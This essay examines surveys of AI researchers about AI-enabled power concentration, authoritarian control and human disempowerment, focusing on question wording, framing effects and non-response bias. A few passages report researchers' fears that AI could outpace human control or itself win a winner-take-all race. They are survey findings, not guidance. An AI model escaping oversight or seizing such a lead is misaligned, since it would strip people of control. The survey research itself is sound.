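| 10 | Jobs | Jobs |

Seven of the ten researchers are seriously concerned about rulers, but only researcher 7 names them in answer to the open question. The other six worry more about something else, and the question allows only one answer. Researchers 5 and 9 name problems that weren't on the list.

The open question would give the same result if researcher 7 were the only one of the ten with any concern about rulers. A share of 10% therefore shows that at least one person in ten has the worry, but not how many more do. The 3.9% who mentioned power concentration are likewise compatible with serious concern among 5% of researchers or 95%.

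Respondents also have to decide what "most worries you" means. Hype appeared in 5.1% of replies and the public's misunderstanding of AI in 5.4%, both more often than power concentration. It seems unlikely that all the researchers who named hype think it is worse than a few companies or governments controlling a powerful technology. Some probably named what bothers them most often at work, or what they consider most certain to happen, rather than what would do the most harm.

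The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, during a British general election and part of an American presidential campaign, and one respondent worried about fake videos influencing how people vote. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers who have seen those models might now name different worries.

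### The same researchers with a list in front of them

O'Donovan and colleagues also gave their respondents a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives and asked them to tick those they agreed with. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open replies, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. Both questions went to the same people in the same survey, so different samples can't be the main reason for these gaps.

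Besides reminding people of problems they might not have thought of, the list let them tick several items, whereas the open question asked for one. Ticking an item meant only that AI *could* have this effect, which someone can believe without worrying about it much. The organisers took the list from a 2023 survey of the British public by the ONS, the national statistics office, which had asked people about effects on their own lives and also let them choose several.

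The organisers could have measured the effect of the reminder alone by asking a random half of the respondents to choose their biggest worry from a list and the other half to write theirs down. In the example of the ten researchers, everyone remembered all their concerns, so the whole gap came from the limit of one answer. Real respondents forget things, so a list should widen the gap. A researcher who hasn't thought about dictators for months may sincerely rate them an extreme concern once a questionnaire mentions them.

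A majority of the researchers agreed with the statement that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, lists concern about who sets the research agenda among its main findings. Yet only 3.9% of the open replies mentioned power concentration, 2.1% criticised technology companies and 0.9% were about the norms and direction of AI research. Together, these account for at most 6.9% of the open replies.

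So most of these researchers do object to one mild form of concentrated power when asked about it. But a professor can resent that companies decide which research gets funded without expecting those companies to gain power over a government. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which may have raised the majority a little.

### What the 25 interviewed researchers meant by concentrated power

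Nine of the participants in the interview study were academics, seven worked at frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced AI), four had left such laboratories, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofit organisations. The interviewer looked for a range of views, including contrarian ones, among leading researchers rather than choosing participants at random, and asked each participant to suggest others who might see things differently.

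The most common concern, raised in 18 of the 25 interviews, was that automating AI research would make other AI risks worse. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Power concentration came up in six, tied for third with the fear that people would lose their jobs or their relevance. One person sorted the answers into themes, and nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

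Field, who ran the study, explains in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that these six expected a winner-take-all race, in which the first to build AI that can improve itself could pull permanently ahead of everyone else. One participant described the prize as "permanent control over the future of AI development".

The winner could be a company, a government or the AI itself. A company with a permanent lead would be a clear case of power centralization. A government with one might use it to control its own population or dominate other states. If the AI pulled ahead, human groups might not gain any power, so that outcome belongs with fears about misaligned AI.

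Controlling AI development is also different from controlling a country. A company whose models were five years ahead of everyone else's would still have to turn that lead into money, weapons or influence over ministers before it could take over a country, and a government could try to prevent any of these.

Secrecy could make that harder. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected AI companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, and only four expected full public release. The other six expected a mixture, such as a company selling a weaker version and keeping the best one. One participant called internal-only use "a big risk factor", because the public would know less about what the models can do. But participants were forecasting business decisions, which they could do without worrying about concentrated power.

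Some participants doubted that a lead could last. In three interviews, they expected knowledge to spread through staff changing jobs, spying, or rivals making the same discoveries. In four, they argued that AI companies know too little about other industries to exploit their models on their own, and would earn more by selling access to the models.

The study's published findings mention authoritarian control as a risk of restraining AI, rather than a risk of rulers using it. When the interviewer asked about "red lines", limits on AI development that nobody should cross, some participants objected that enforcing them would probably take authoritarian levels of control or unjustifiable surveillance.

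### Laboratories and universities

Researchers at frontier laboratories said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues and their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject at a university risks ridicule. Power concentration came up only six times, too few to compare the groups directly on that concern. But academics probably had less cause to mention it, because someone who expects gradual progress that competitors can match has little reason to fear a permanent winner.

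Participants offered Field three explanations for the divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, employees have seen rapid progress firsthand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do. That incentive makes employees' fear of a single winner hard to interpret, because the claim that the first company to automate AI research could dominate everyone else also makes such a company look like an extremely attractive investment.

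### How the interview led towards power

Nobody gave the participants a list of risks, but the interview had prepared them for some answers more than others. The interviewer asked about risks in the tenth of 14 core questions, after participants had already discussed how AI could speed up AI research, whether this might lead to explosive growth, and whether companies would release such systems or keep them to themselves.

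Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it automates its research, and then works ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research six months later, the leader has done another five years' worth. A participant who has just been thinking about such a feedback loop, and about a company that shares it with nobody, can easily go on to think of power concentration, with one winner taking all. Someone asked only "What one thing most worries you about AI?" could just as well think of fake videos or a chatbot that invents facts.

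The wording of the risk question probably also influenced the most common answer. The interviewer asked whether automated AI research would create risks or significantly amplify other ones, and 18 participants said it would amplify other risks. Power concentration, however, wasn't in the question.

Participants could also raise as many concerns as they liked, so the 24% isn't directly comparable with the 3.9%. The 24% is imprecise too, because even if the 25 participants had been a random sample of researchers, six mentions would be compatible with a true share between about 9% and 45%.

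Perhaps more surprisingly, 19 of the 25 didn't raise concentrated power even though the conversation had come so close to the subject. Some may have thought it unlikely, and others may have thought they had covered it by saying that automated research makes every other risk worse.

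## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

On some topics, the wording changes the answer a lot. AI researchers who answered the 2023 ESPAI in one format expected human-level AI in 17 years, while those who answered in another expected it in 34. None of the main surveys made a comparison like this for a question about AI-enabled population control or power seizure, so any framing effect on those answers can only be inferred from other topics.

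### Why concern can't be converted into probability

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their concern ratings can't show whether respondents consider a scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

Suppose three researchers each estimate how likely AI-enabled population control is over the next thirty years and how harmful it would be. Harm is scored here from 0 to 100, and each researcher bases their level of concern on the probability multiplied by the harm score.

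| Researcher | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4 | 2.8 | Substantial |
| B | 3% | 95 | 2.9 | Substantial |
| C | 95% | 1 | 1.0 | A little |

Researcher A expects many governments to track dissidents with AI, but thinks people will mostly find ways around it. B expects nearly all such attempts to fail, but thinks one success could last forever. A and B choose the same answer even though A's probability is more than twenty times B's. C is the most certain that it will happen but the least concerned, because C thinks secret police are already effective enough without AI.

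A and B would also change their answers for different reasons. Better encryption might reassure A by making surveillance harder, while B might be less worried after learning that even dictatorships with excellent AI tend to collapse within a generation. If the share of concerned researchers fell between two rounds of the survey, nobody could tell from the ratings which kind of reassurance was responsible.

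Respondents probably don't multiply likelihood by harm. "Substantial" has no agreed meaning, so two people with identical views about likelihood and harm can still choose different words. Respondents are also rating how much concern a scenario *deserves*, so a researcher who thinks the public ignores surveillance and talks too much about killer robots might rate surveillance higher for that reason alone.

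The 2024 round of the survey allows a rough check of how concern relates to probability, although for a different danger. Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power. But only 43% considered an AI that causes a catastrophe a substantial or extreme concern. The eight-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

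If both questions covered the same event, some researchers must have thought that a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction didn't deserve substantial concern. Another explanation is that the concern question covered only thirty years, while most respondents to the probability question had no time limit. Someone who expects a disaster in 2080 could have given it a high probability without being very concerned about that period. The survey has no probability question about authoritarian rulers, so even this rough comparison isn't possible for that scenario.

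### Rating scenarios one at a time or choosing between them

ESPAI respondents rated each scenario separately, so they could call all eleven a substantial concern. A respondent who did this raised every scenario's share equally and did not show which scenarios concerned them most.

Ranking forces people to choose but, like the Delphi study's top threes, doesn't show how worried they are.

Splitting an item into several narrower ones also affects the two methods differently. Suppose 24% of panelists put "rulers using AI to control their populations" among their top three concerns, and the organisers then replace this item with separate ones for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. If each of those panelists keeps only one of the new items in their top three, and their choices split evenly, each item gets 8% and the subject seems to have dropped far down the list. In a survey that asks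 for separate ratings, all three items could keep the original item's high rating.

Question wording may have influenced the results of the Delphi study, where power centralization ranked fourth by expected severity and second among top concerns. But we can't tell how much from these two rankings, because they also differ in who answered and in what they measure.

### Three wordings of a question about catastrophe

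Asking for a probability avoids the ambiguity of "substantial", but the answers still depend on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, lists significant framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

The most relevant example is an ESPAI question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its three versions differ in the cause or the period. The table gives the medians, with the means in brackets.

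| Cause and period | 2022 | 2023 | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first. If humans go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, such as a terrorist group using an AI it fully controls to design a virus. The broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one, yet researchers gave the narrower one higher probabilities in both years.

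AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, and any difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording or from chance. In 2023, the means for the first two versions differed by 3.2 points, and chance alone would rarely have produced a gap of more than about 2.3 points. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but chance could explain it because each group had only about 150 people.

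Perhaps the second version drew higher answers because it suggests how the disaster would happen. People sometimes judge a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "A factory fire caused by an overheated battery" can seem more likely than "a factory fire" to someone who hadn't thought of batteries. Some researchers may also have misread the second version as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI, which would be a higher probability.

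The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must belong to the version about control, since it is the only one with a median of 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. The mean for the version about control was only about a fifth higher than for the general version.

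The same caution applies to the change between 2023 and 2024. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half the respondents received this version, as in 2023, chance alone could produce a rise of about two points in the mean.

The 2024 mean for the three versions combined was 18.2%, based on 1,489 answers. Portfolio gives no separate results for the control and 100-year versions, so it doesn't show whether the control version still drew higher answers. The combined mean is almost the same as the general version's, but that could happen if the control version's mean was well above it and the 100-year version's was well below.

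### Would a human dictatorship count as disempowerment?

Like the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, ESPAI respondents had to decide for themselves whether "disempowerment" includes a permanent human tyranny, such as one founded by a dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI soldiers.

News reports in other languages suggest that "disempowerment" is hard to define precisely. Portfolio translated it into Hungarian as a loss of power, while SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, used a word that means "weakening". A world dictatorship fits "loss of power" better than "weakening", since it might leave humanity as a whole richer and technologically stronger.

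The wording about cause matters as well. If a human dictatorship counts as disempowerment at all, it belongs in the general version, because AI advances made the conquest possible. The 100-year version would also include it if it happened within that period. But the version about control would normally exclude it, because the dictator's AI does what he tells it. A respondent could include it only by reading "human inability to control" AI as society's failure to control how powerful people use it.

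It may therefore be tempting to estimate the probability of human tyranny by subtracting the answers about loss of control from the answers about AI advances in general. The remainder should include tyranny, along with other disasters in which people remain in control of their AI. With the 2023 means, the calculation is:

16.2% − 19.4% = −3.2%

The method fails because it gives a negative probability, which is impossible. The difference in wording changed the answers by more than whatever probability respondents gave to disasters with controllable AI, and the published results can't separate the two.

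AI Impacts says it chose the broad wording to include scenarios that effectively end humanity, even if some people survive. It concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the proportion is low. Some respondents named other dangers in written comments. AI Impacts also notes that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

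Journalists can easily lose these distinctions when they report the results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the finding as a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. But the version of the question about uncontrollable AI had a median answer of 10%, and no version asked about extinction alone. Readers of the article would have no reason to suspect that some respondents might have been thinking of a dictatorship.

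### What happens when people have to divide 100%

The 2023 ESPAI also repeated the question asking respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI. The median for the worst category, "extremely bad", was 5% and the mean was 9%.

The mean answer for this category was 9%, much lower than the 16.2% mean for the general version of the catastrophe question. If anything, it should have been higher, because the category is at least as broad as extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that the technology would arrive.

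People may think harder about good outcomes when they have to assign them a probability. If so, a question that mentions only a catastrophe would lead to higher estimates of its probability. But the difference in 2022 was much smaller, with means of 14% and 15.7%, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

Asking people to divide 100% among several options can also push an answer up. Suppose a panelist in the Delphi study had no firm view about power centralization and spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels of harm. Catastrophic harm, the top level, would get 20%, close to the panel's average of 18%. If the organisers had split that level into two, for disasters above and below 100 million deaths, an even spread over the six levels would give catastrophic harm 33%. Nobody has tested how many panelists answered this way.

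The number of options could have similarly affected the 2020 survey's figure for misuse. If the organisers had split misuse into "terrorism" and "tyranny", respondents might well have given more to the two together than they gave to misuse.

### Asking for a date or for a chance

The survey organisers also tested the effect of question format on forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the others for the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and found that the chance reached 50% after 17 years for respondents who gave years and after 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

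The combined forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which the organisers considered a striking change, but the difference between the two formats was larger. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

The Delphi study and LEAP both fix a date, 2030 in one and 2040 in the other, and ask what will have happened by then. In ESPAI, fixing the date led to later forecasts, and so lower probabilities for any given year, than fixing the probability and asking for the date. If the same effect applies to political questions, experts might sound more alarmed if asked in what year the chance of four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies will reach 25%. This is a guess, because wording may affect forecasts about government differently from forecasts about technology.

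The gap was even larger when ESPAI asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. Portfolio reports that the dates in the 2024 round were 2042 and 2098. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

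The wording may not be the only reason for this gap. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

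A survey on dictatorship could have a similar problem. Someone might readily agree that AI could let a ruler control a population, then become more doubtful after considering in turn how the ruler would replace his informers, censors, prison guards and army officers.

Some changes in wording make no visible difference. In 2023, some respondents saw an older description of AI safety research, and others saw the same description with an added example about reducing bias in AI models. Their views on how much society should prioritise safety research were so similar that Grace and colleagues combined the two groups.

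### Does "5%" really mean 5%?

The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues with college graduates rather than AI specialists. One group first read the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

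Unlike the other group, this one saw examples and answered in a "1 in X" format, so the comparison doesn't show which difference had the greater effect. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might be less susceptible to these effects because of their expertise and quantitative training, but ESPAI didn't repeat the experiment on them.

Critics have used this result to argue that people who answer "5%" may really mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%, because they aren't used to expressing tiny probabilities and feel that they should give a whole number. AI Impacts has four replies:

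- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave much higher answers. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
- The effect is extreme and, to AI Impacts' knowledge, only one study has observed it. Even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who have thought less. If more reflection led to tiny probabilities, the opposite should be true.

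The first reply is strong against the idea that respondents rounded up, but weaker against the possibility that they had no number in mind and used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously". Such respondents might accept 0.1% just as readily if the questionnaire made it look normal, even though they aren't hiding a true belief of 0.0001%. The objection to the 2020 survey's list of probabilities, most of which were below 10%, rests on the same idea.

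The last reply has a different weakness. People who find the danger absurd are unlikely to spend much time thinking about it, so those who have thought about it a lot may have been more worried from the start. Their answers don't show what a sceptical researcher would say after thinking about it for a month.

AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may mean tiny fractions of a percent, but this would hardly affect the overall results. If 30% of respondents answered 1% and all meant practically zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.3 percentage points and leave a median of 5% unchanged.

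The dispute matters more for some political events than for others. Few people would put the chance that some ruler uses AI to control his population at one in a million, so examples about lightning seem unlikely to change their answers much. People could much more easily put the risk of a permanent world dictatorship at either 1% or 0.001%, and they may have little to guide them except the numbers the survey shows them.

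### A share of the panel reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute accidentally changed the meaning of one LEAP result in reporting it. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

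The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of its first results, a reader objected that this was misleading because a description can be the best match of the three without being accurate, and because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win the election.

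Three experts with very different beliefs could all have predicted about 23%:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" otherwise | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| E | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| F | 0% | Not applicable | 23% | 23% |

Expert D trusts the panel to judge correctly, so D's predicted share equals D's probability. E expects the panel to make some mistakes. F is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects almost a quarter of the panel to say it was.

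The institute corrected its report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. The original question suited LEAP's aim of collecting forecasts that it can check, because anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. But respondents could have made the same mistake as the institute. If some gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the vote, the average combines two kinds of answer.

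The mistake affects how a reader might use LEAP's forecast about authoritarian states. The median expert gave a 25% chance of four or more such states if progress is rapid. A reader who takes 23% as the probability of rapid progress and multiplies the two gets about a 5.8% chance of both. With expert E's probability of 10%, the result is 2.5%. The correction doesn't change the 25% forecast, which doesn't depend on this question.

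### Which effects apply to questions about authoritarian control?

None of these experiments varied the wording of an item about authoritarian control. The closest comparison is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where LEAP panelists forecast the number of authoritarian states with and without assuming rapid AI progress. But that assumption changes what they are forecasting, so a difference between the answers wouldn't be a framing effect.

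Questions about concern and questions about probability measure different things, so no experiment is needed to show that difference. The other wording effects might be larger or smaller for dictatorship than for extinction or human-level AI. The conjunction fallacy seems the most likely to carry over. Experts could give a higher probability to a vivid scenario, such as a general storming parliament with a drone army, than to AI-enabled power seizure overall, even though the broader category includes that scenario.

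AI Impacts' existing data could show whether reading about dictators and other AI dangers changes estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. A random half of the 2023 respondents rated how concerning eleven scenarios were, including one about authoritarian rulers, before answering the final question, about extinction or disempowerment. The other half answered that question without seeing those scenarios. If the first group gave higher probabilities, thinking about dictators might have led some of them to count tyranny as disempowerment. But they had also just read about engineered viruses and deepfakes, so the comparison couldn't show that the scenario about dictators caused the difference.

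## How much do the answers depend on who is asked?

AI Impacts has checked whether unusually worried researchers skewed its results on human extinction, and found little sign that they did. Its preprint and FAQ report no such check for the question about authoritarian rulers, so nobody knows how much the 73% from the 2023 ESPAI depends on who replied.

Who gets invited may matter more. The largest surveys went to people who publish AI research, few of whom probably study coups or secret police.

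### How the organisers found people

Of the four surveys below, the one with the highest response rate had by far the narrowest list.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI risk scenarios, 2020 | Hand-picked AI safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
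| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 7.6% or 4.3% |

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications and found email addresses for 92% of them, most of which worked. They first tested the invitation on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

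A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors who had posted preprints in four AI-related fields since 2020, and invited a random sample of 99,516. They sent two reminders and did not pay participants.

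AI Impacts puts the response rate of that survey at 4% and compares it with its own 15%, which is a little unfair because the two rates are calculated differently. The 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, after they had excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Counting only people who reached the end gives rates of about 14% for ESPAI and 5% for the other survey. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, perhaps because of the money and the extra reminders.

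### Why 56% isn't necessarily better than 15%

Many of the 135 people invited to the 2020 survey presumably went into AI safety or governance because they already considered AI dangerous. If all 135 had replied, the survey would have shown exactly what that group thought, but it would have been no better a guide to the views of authors at a machine-learning conference.

A low response rate, on the other hand, distorts a result only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. For a share such as "seriously concerned about rulers", the error is:

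error = share of invited people who did not reply × (share concerned among those who replied − share concerned among those who did not)

A survey with a lower response rate can be more accurate about the people it contacted, because the error also depends on how much those who reply differ from those who don't. If 15% reply and are 5 points more concerned than the rest, the survey's figure is about 4 points too high (0.85 × 5). If 56% reply and are 20 points more concerned, it is about 9 points too high (0.44 × 20).

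Nobody knows the views of the researchers who didn't reply. The share of all researchers invited in 2023 who were seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 96%, if all of them were. It would be below half only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents were concerned, which is 27 points lower than among those who replied. A gap that wide would need a strong cause, such as an invitation that attracted worried people and put off everyone else.

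### The charge against ESPAI

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several AI researchers' complaints about the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Some pointed out that AI Impacts had received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

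Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. But Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he considered the questions about extinction baseless speculation. The results therefore presumably include the answers of at least one critic of the survey.

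Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey mostly reached junior people, who get less email or are keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues, who organised the survey, found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as invited researchers in general, which partly supports her suspicion.

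Mitchell also objected that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. This seems the most relevant complaint for a question about dictators, because researchers who study the social harms of AI, such as abusive surveillance, may well publish at those conferences instead.

### AI Impacts' reply

AI Impacts responds to the concern about its funding by saying that this kind of survey is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please its funders. To reduce non-response bias, it also spent about $100,000 on paying respondents, and it thinks it would be odd to do that and then bias the survey to suit its funders. This seems reasonable, and although the funding is a good reason to look for bias, it isn't evidence of any.

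On the sample itself, AI Impacts has several arguments:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- The payment gave people a reason to reply even if they didn't care about the subject.
- About 95% of those who answered anything got to the end, and the average question had an answer from 96% of the people who saw it. If questions about extinction had annoyed sceptics, more of them should have quit.
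- Only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option for people with a particular interest in the subject.
- Those who had given it little or very little thought had a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

The vague invitation offers only limited protection against self-selection, because it linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations. AI Impacts says the linked pages didn't emphasise extinction. In 2022 it tried several combinations of logos, including Oxford University's and that of an institute known for its warnings about AI. It found no consistent effect on who replied, but concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment.

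The last argument is the strongest. If too many people who work on AI risk had answered the survey and pushed up the result, leaving them out should have lowered it. The median didn't fall, but it can miss a change because so many people answer exactly 5%. Those who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, so a survey with far more of them would have produced a somewhat higher figure.

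A table in the preprint seems to show a much bigger gap, but it probably contains a mistake. In it, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Only 38% of all respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. If the table were right, these two groups would account for nearly all of them, and fewer than 3% of the researchers who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought could have given that answer.

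### Which groups replied less often

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66% and people in Asia 84%. Grace and colleagues later wrote in the journal version of the paper that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the gaps for industry researchers and women.

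These gaps bias the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views. Suppose industry researchers were 25% of the people invited but 15% of those who replied. If 60% of them were seriously concerned about rulers, compared with 75% of everyone else, the survey result would be 73%, while the figure for everyone invited would be 71%.

The known gaps in the sample make little difference to the extinction estimates. The median was 5% for both academics and industry researchers. It was 10% for respondents who earned their first degree in Asia, so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall result. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample.

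### Do the checks carry over to authoritarian rulers?

Some answers depend on who is asked, but missing responses could change the share concerned about rulers only slightly. If half the respondents received the concern items, about 1,389 people should have rated the scenarios, and 1,345 did. Even if the other 44 or so were all unconcerned about rulers, the share would fall from 73% to 71%.

AI Impacts also reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were unconcerned, the share who were concerned would still be about 60%. So people who opened the survey and gave up can't account for the majority, though the much larger number who never opened it still could.

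The check on interest applies less well here because it was about smarter-than-human machines. A researcher who campaigns against police face recognition may never have thought about such machines, so the 10.3% is not an upper limit on the share of respondents with a particular interest in surveillance or human rights.

Nonresponse could also bias the results on this topic in the opposite direction. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Their reasons included that long-term risks draw attention away from "systemic problems". Someone with that complaint might worry little about extinction but a lot about governments using AI on their own citizens. If many such people declined, ESPAI could overstate concern about extinction and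 understate concern about how rulers use AI.

The published answers from Grace and colleagues may allow a partial check without another survey. An analyst could test whether researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI were more or less likely to be concerned about rulers than those who had thought little about it. If the data include workplace and region, the analyst could also give more weight to groups that replied less often. This would not reveal the views of people who ignored the invitation, but it would show whether the 73% depends heavily on one kind of respondent.

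### The missing laboratory staff

Portfolio reports that the organisers think the 2024 round also probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Payments and reminders can't fix this, since only people who have published at those venues are invited.

Staff at frontier AI companies see what the newest systems can do before anyone else, which should help them judge whether software could soon replace a dictator's censors. But they may be reluctant to think badly of a technology their employer sells to governments. It isn't clear whether surveying more of them would raise or lower the share of respondents concerned about rulers' use of AI.

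The organisers also removed people they had invited by mistake, which cut the number of replies from 2,052 to 1,580. The response rate was lower and fewer people from the leading companies took part, so the small fall in concern between 2023 and 2024 could reflect a change in who responded, even if no individual researcher became less worried.

### Should anyone ask AI researchers to forecast politics?

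O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI organisers made a more basic mistake by treating AI researchers as experts with privileged access to the future. In their view, asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. They would rather ask researchers to reflect on their own field, and want policymakers to focus on harms that already concern the public.

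Dietterich had told Scientific American something similar. He doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and noted that nobody asks them to justify their predictions.

AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts aren't reliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. That would be very reassuring if it were true, but even rough guesses are enough to show that it is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who decides not to regulate police use of AI is guessing that the harm will be small, even if nobody writes down a number. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

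The reply is a good answer to the view that nobody should ask. It is a weaker defence of asking AI researchers in particular, because a minister who needs a guess about dictatorship could ask someone else. The charge that surveys like ESPAI hide disagreement is only partly fair, since the organisers describe the spread of answers at length. The question about authoritarian rulers asks respondents how concerned they are, so it doesn't rely on their ability to predict the future in the way a question about probabilities might.

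Grace and colleagues add that averaging many noisy guesses can produce a fairly accurate one. That helps only if the errors point in different directions. If most machine-learning researchers learned about dictatorship from the same news stories, surveying another thousand of them would not correct the errors they share.

### Who knows about coups and repression?

Whether AI could keep a ruler in power is only partly a technical question. A political scientist who studies repression is better placed than a programmer to judge whether arresting people flagged by surveillance software would frighten the opposition or enrage it. An army officer may have a better idea of whether soldiers would fire on a crowd protesting the arrests.

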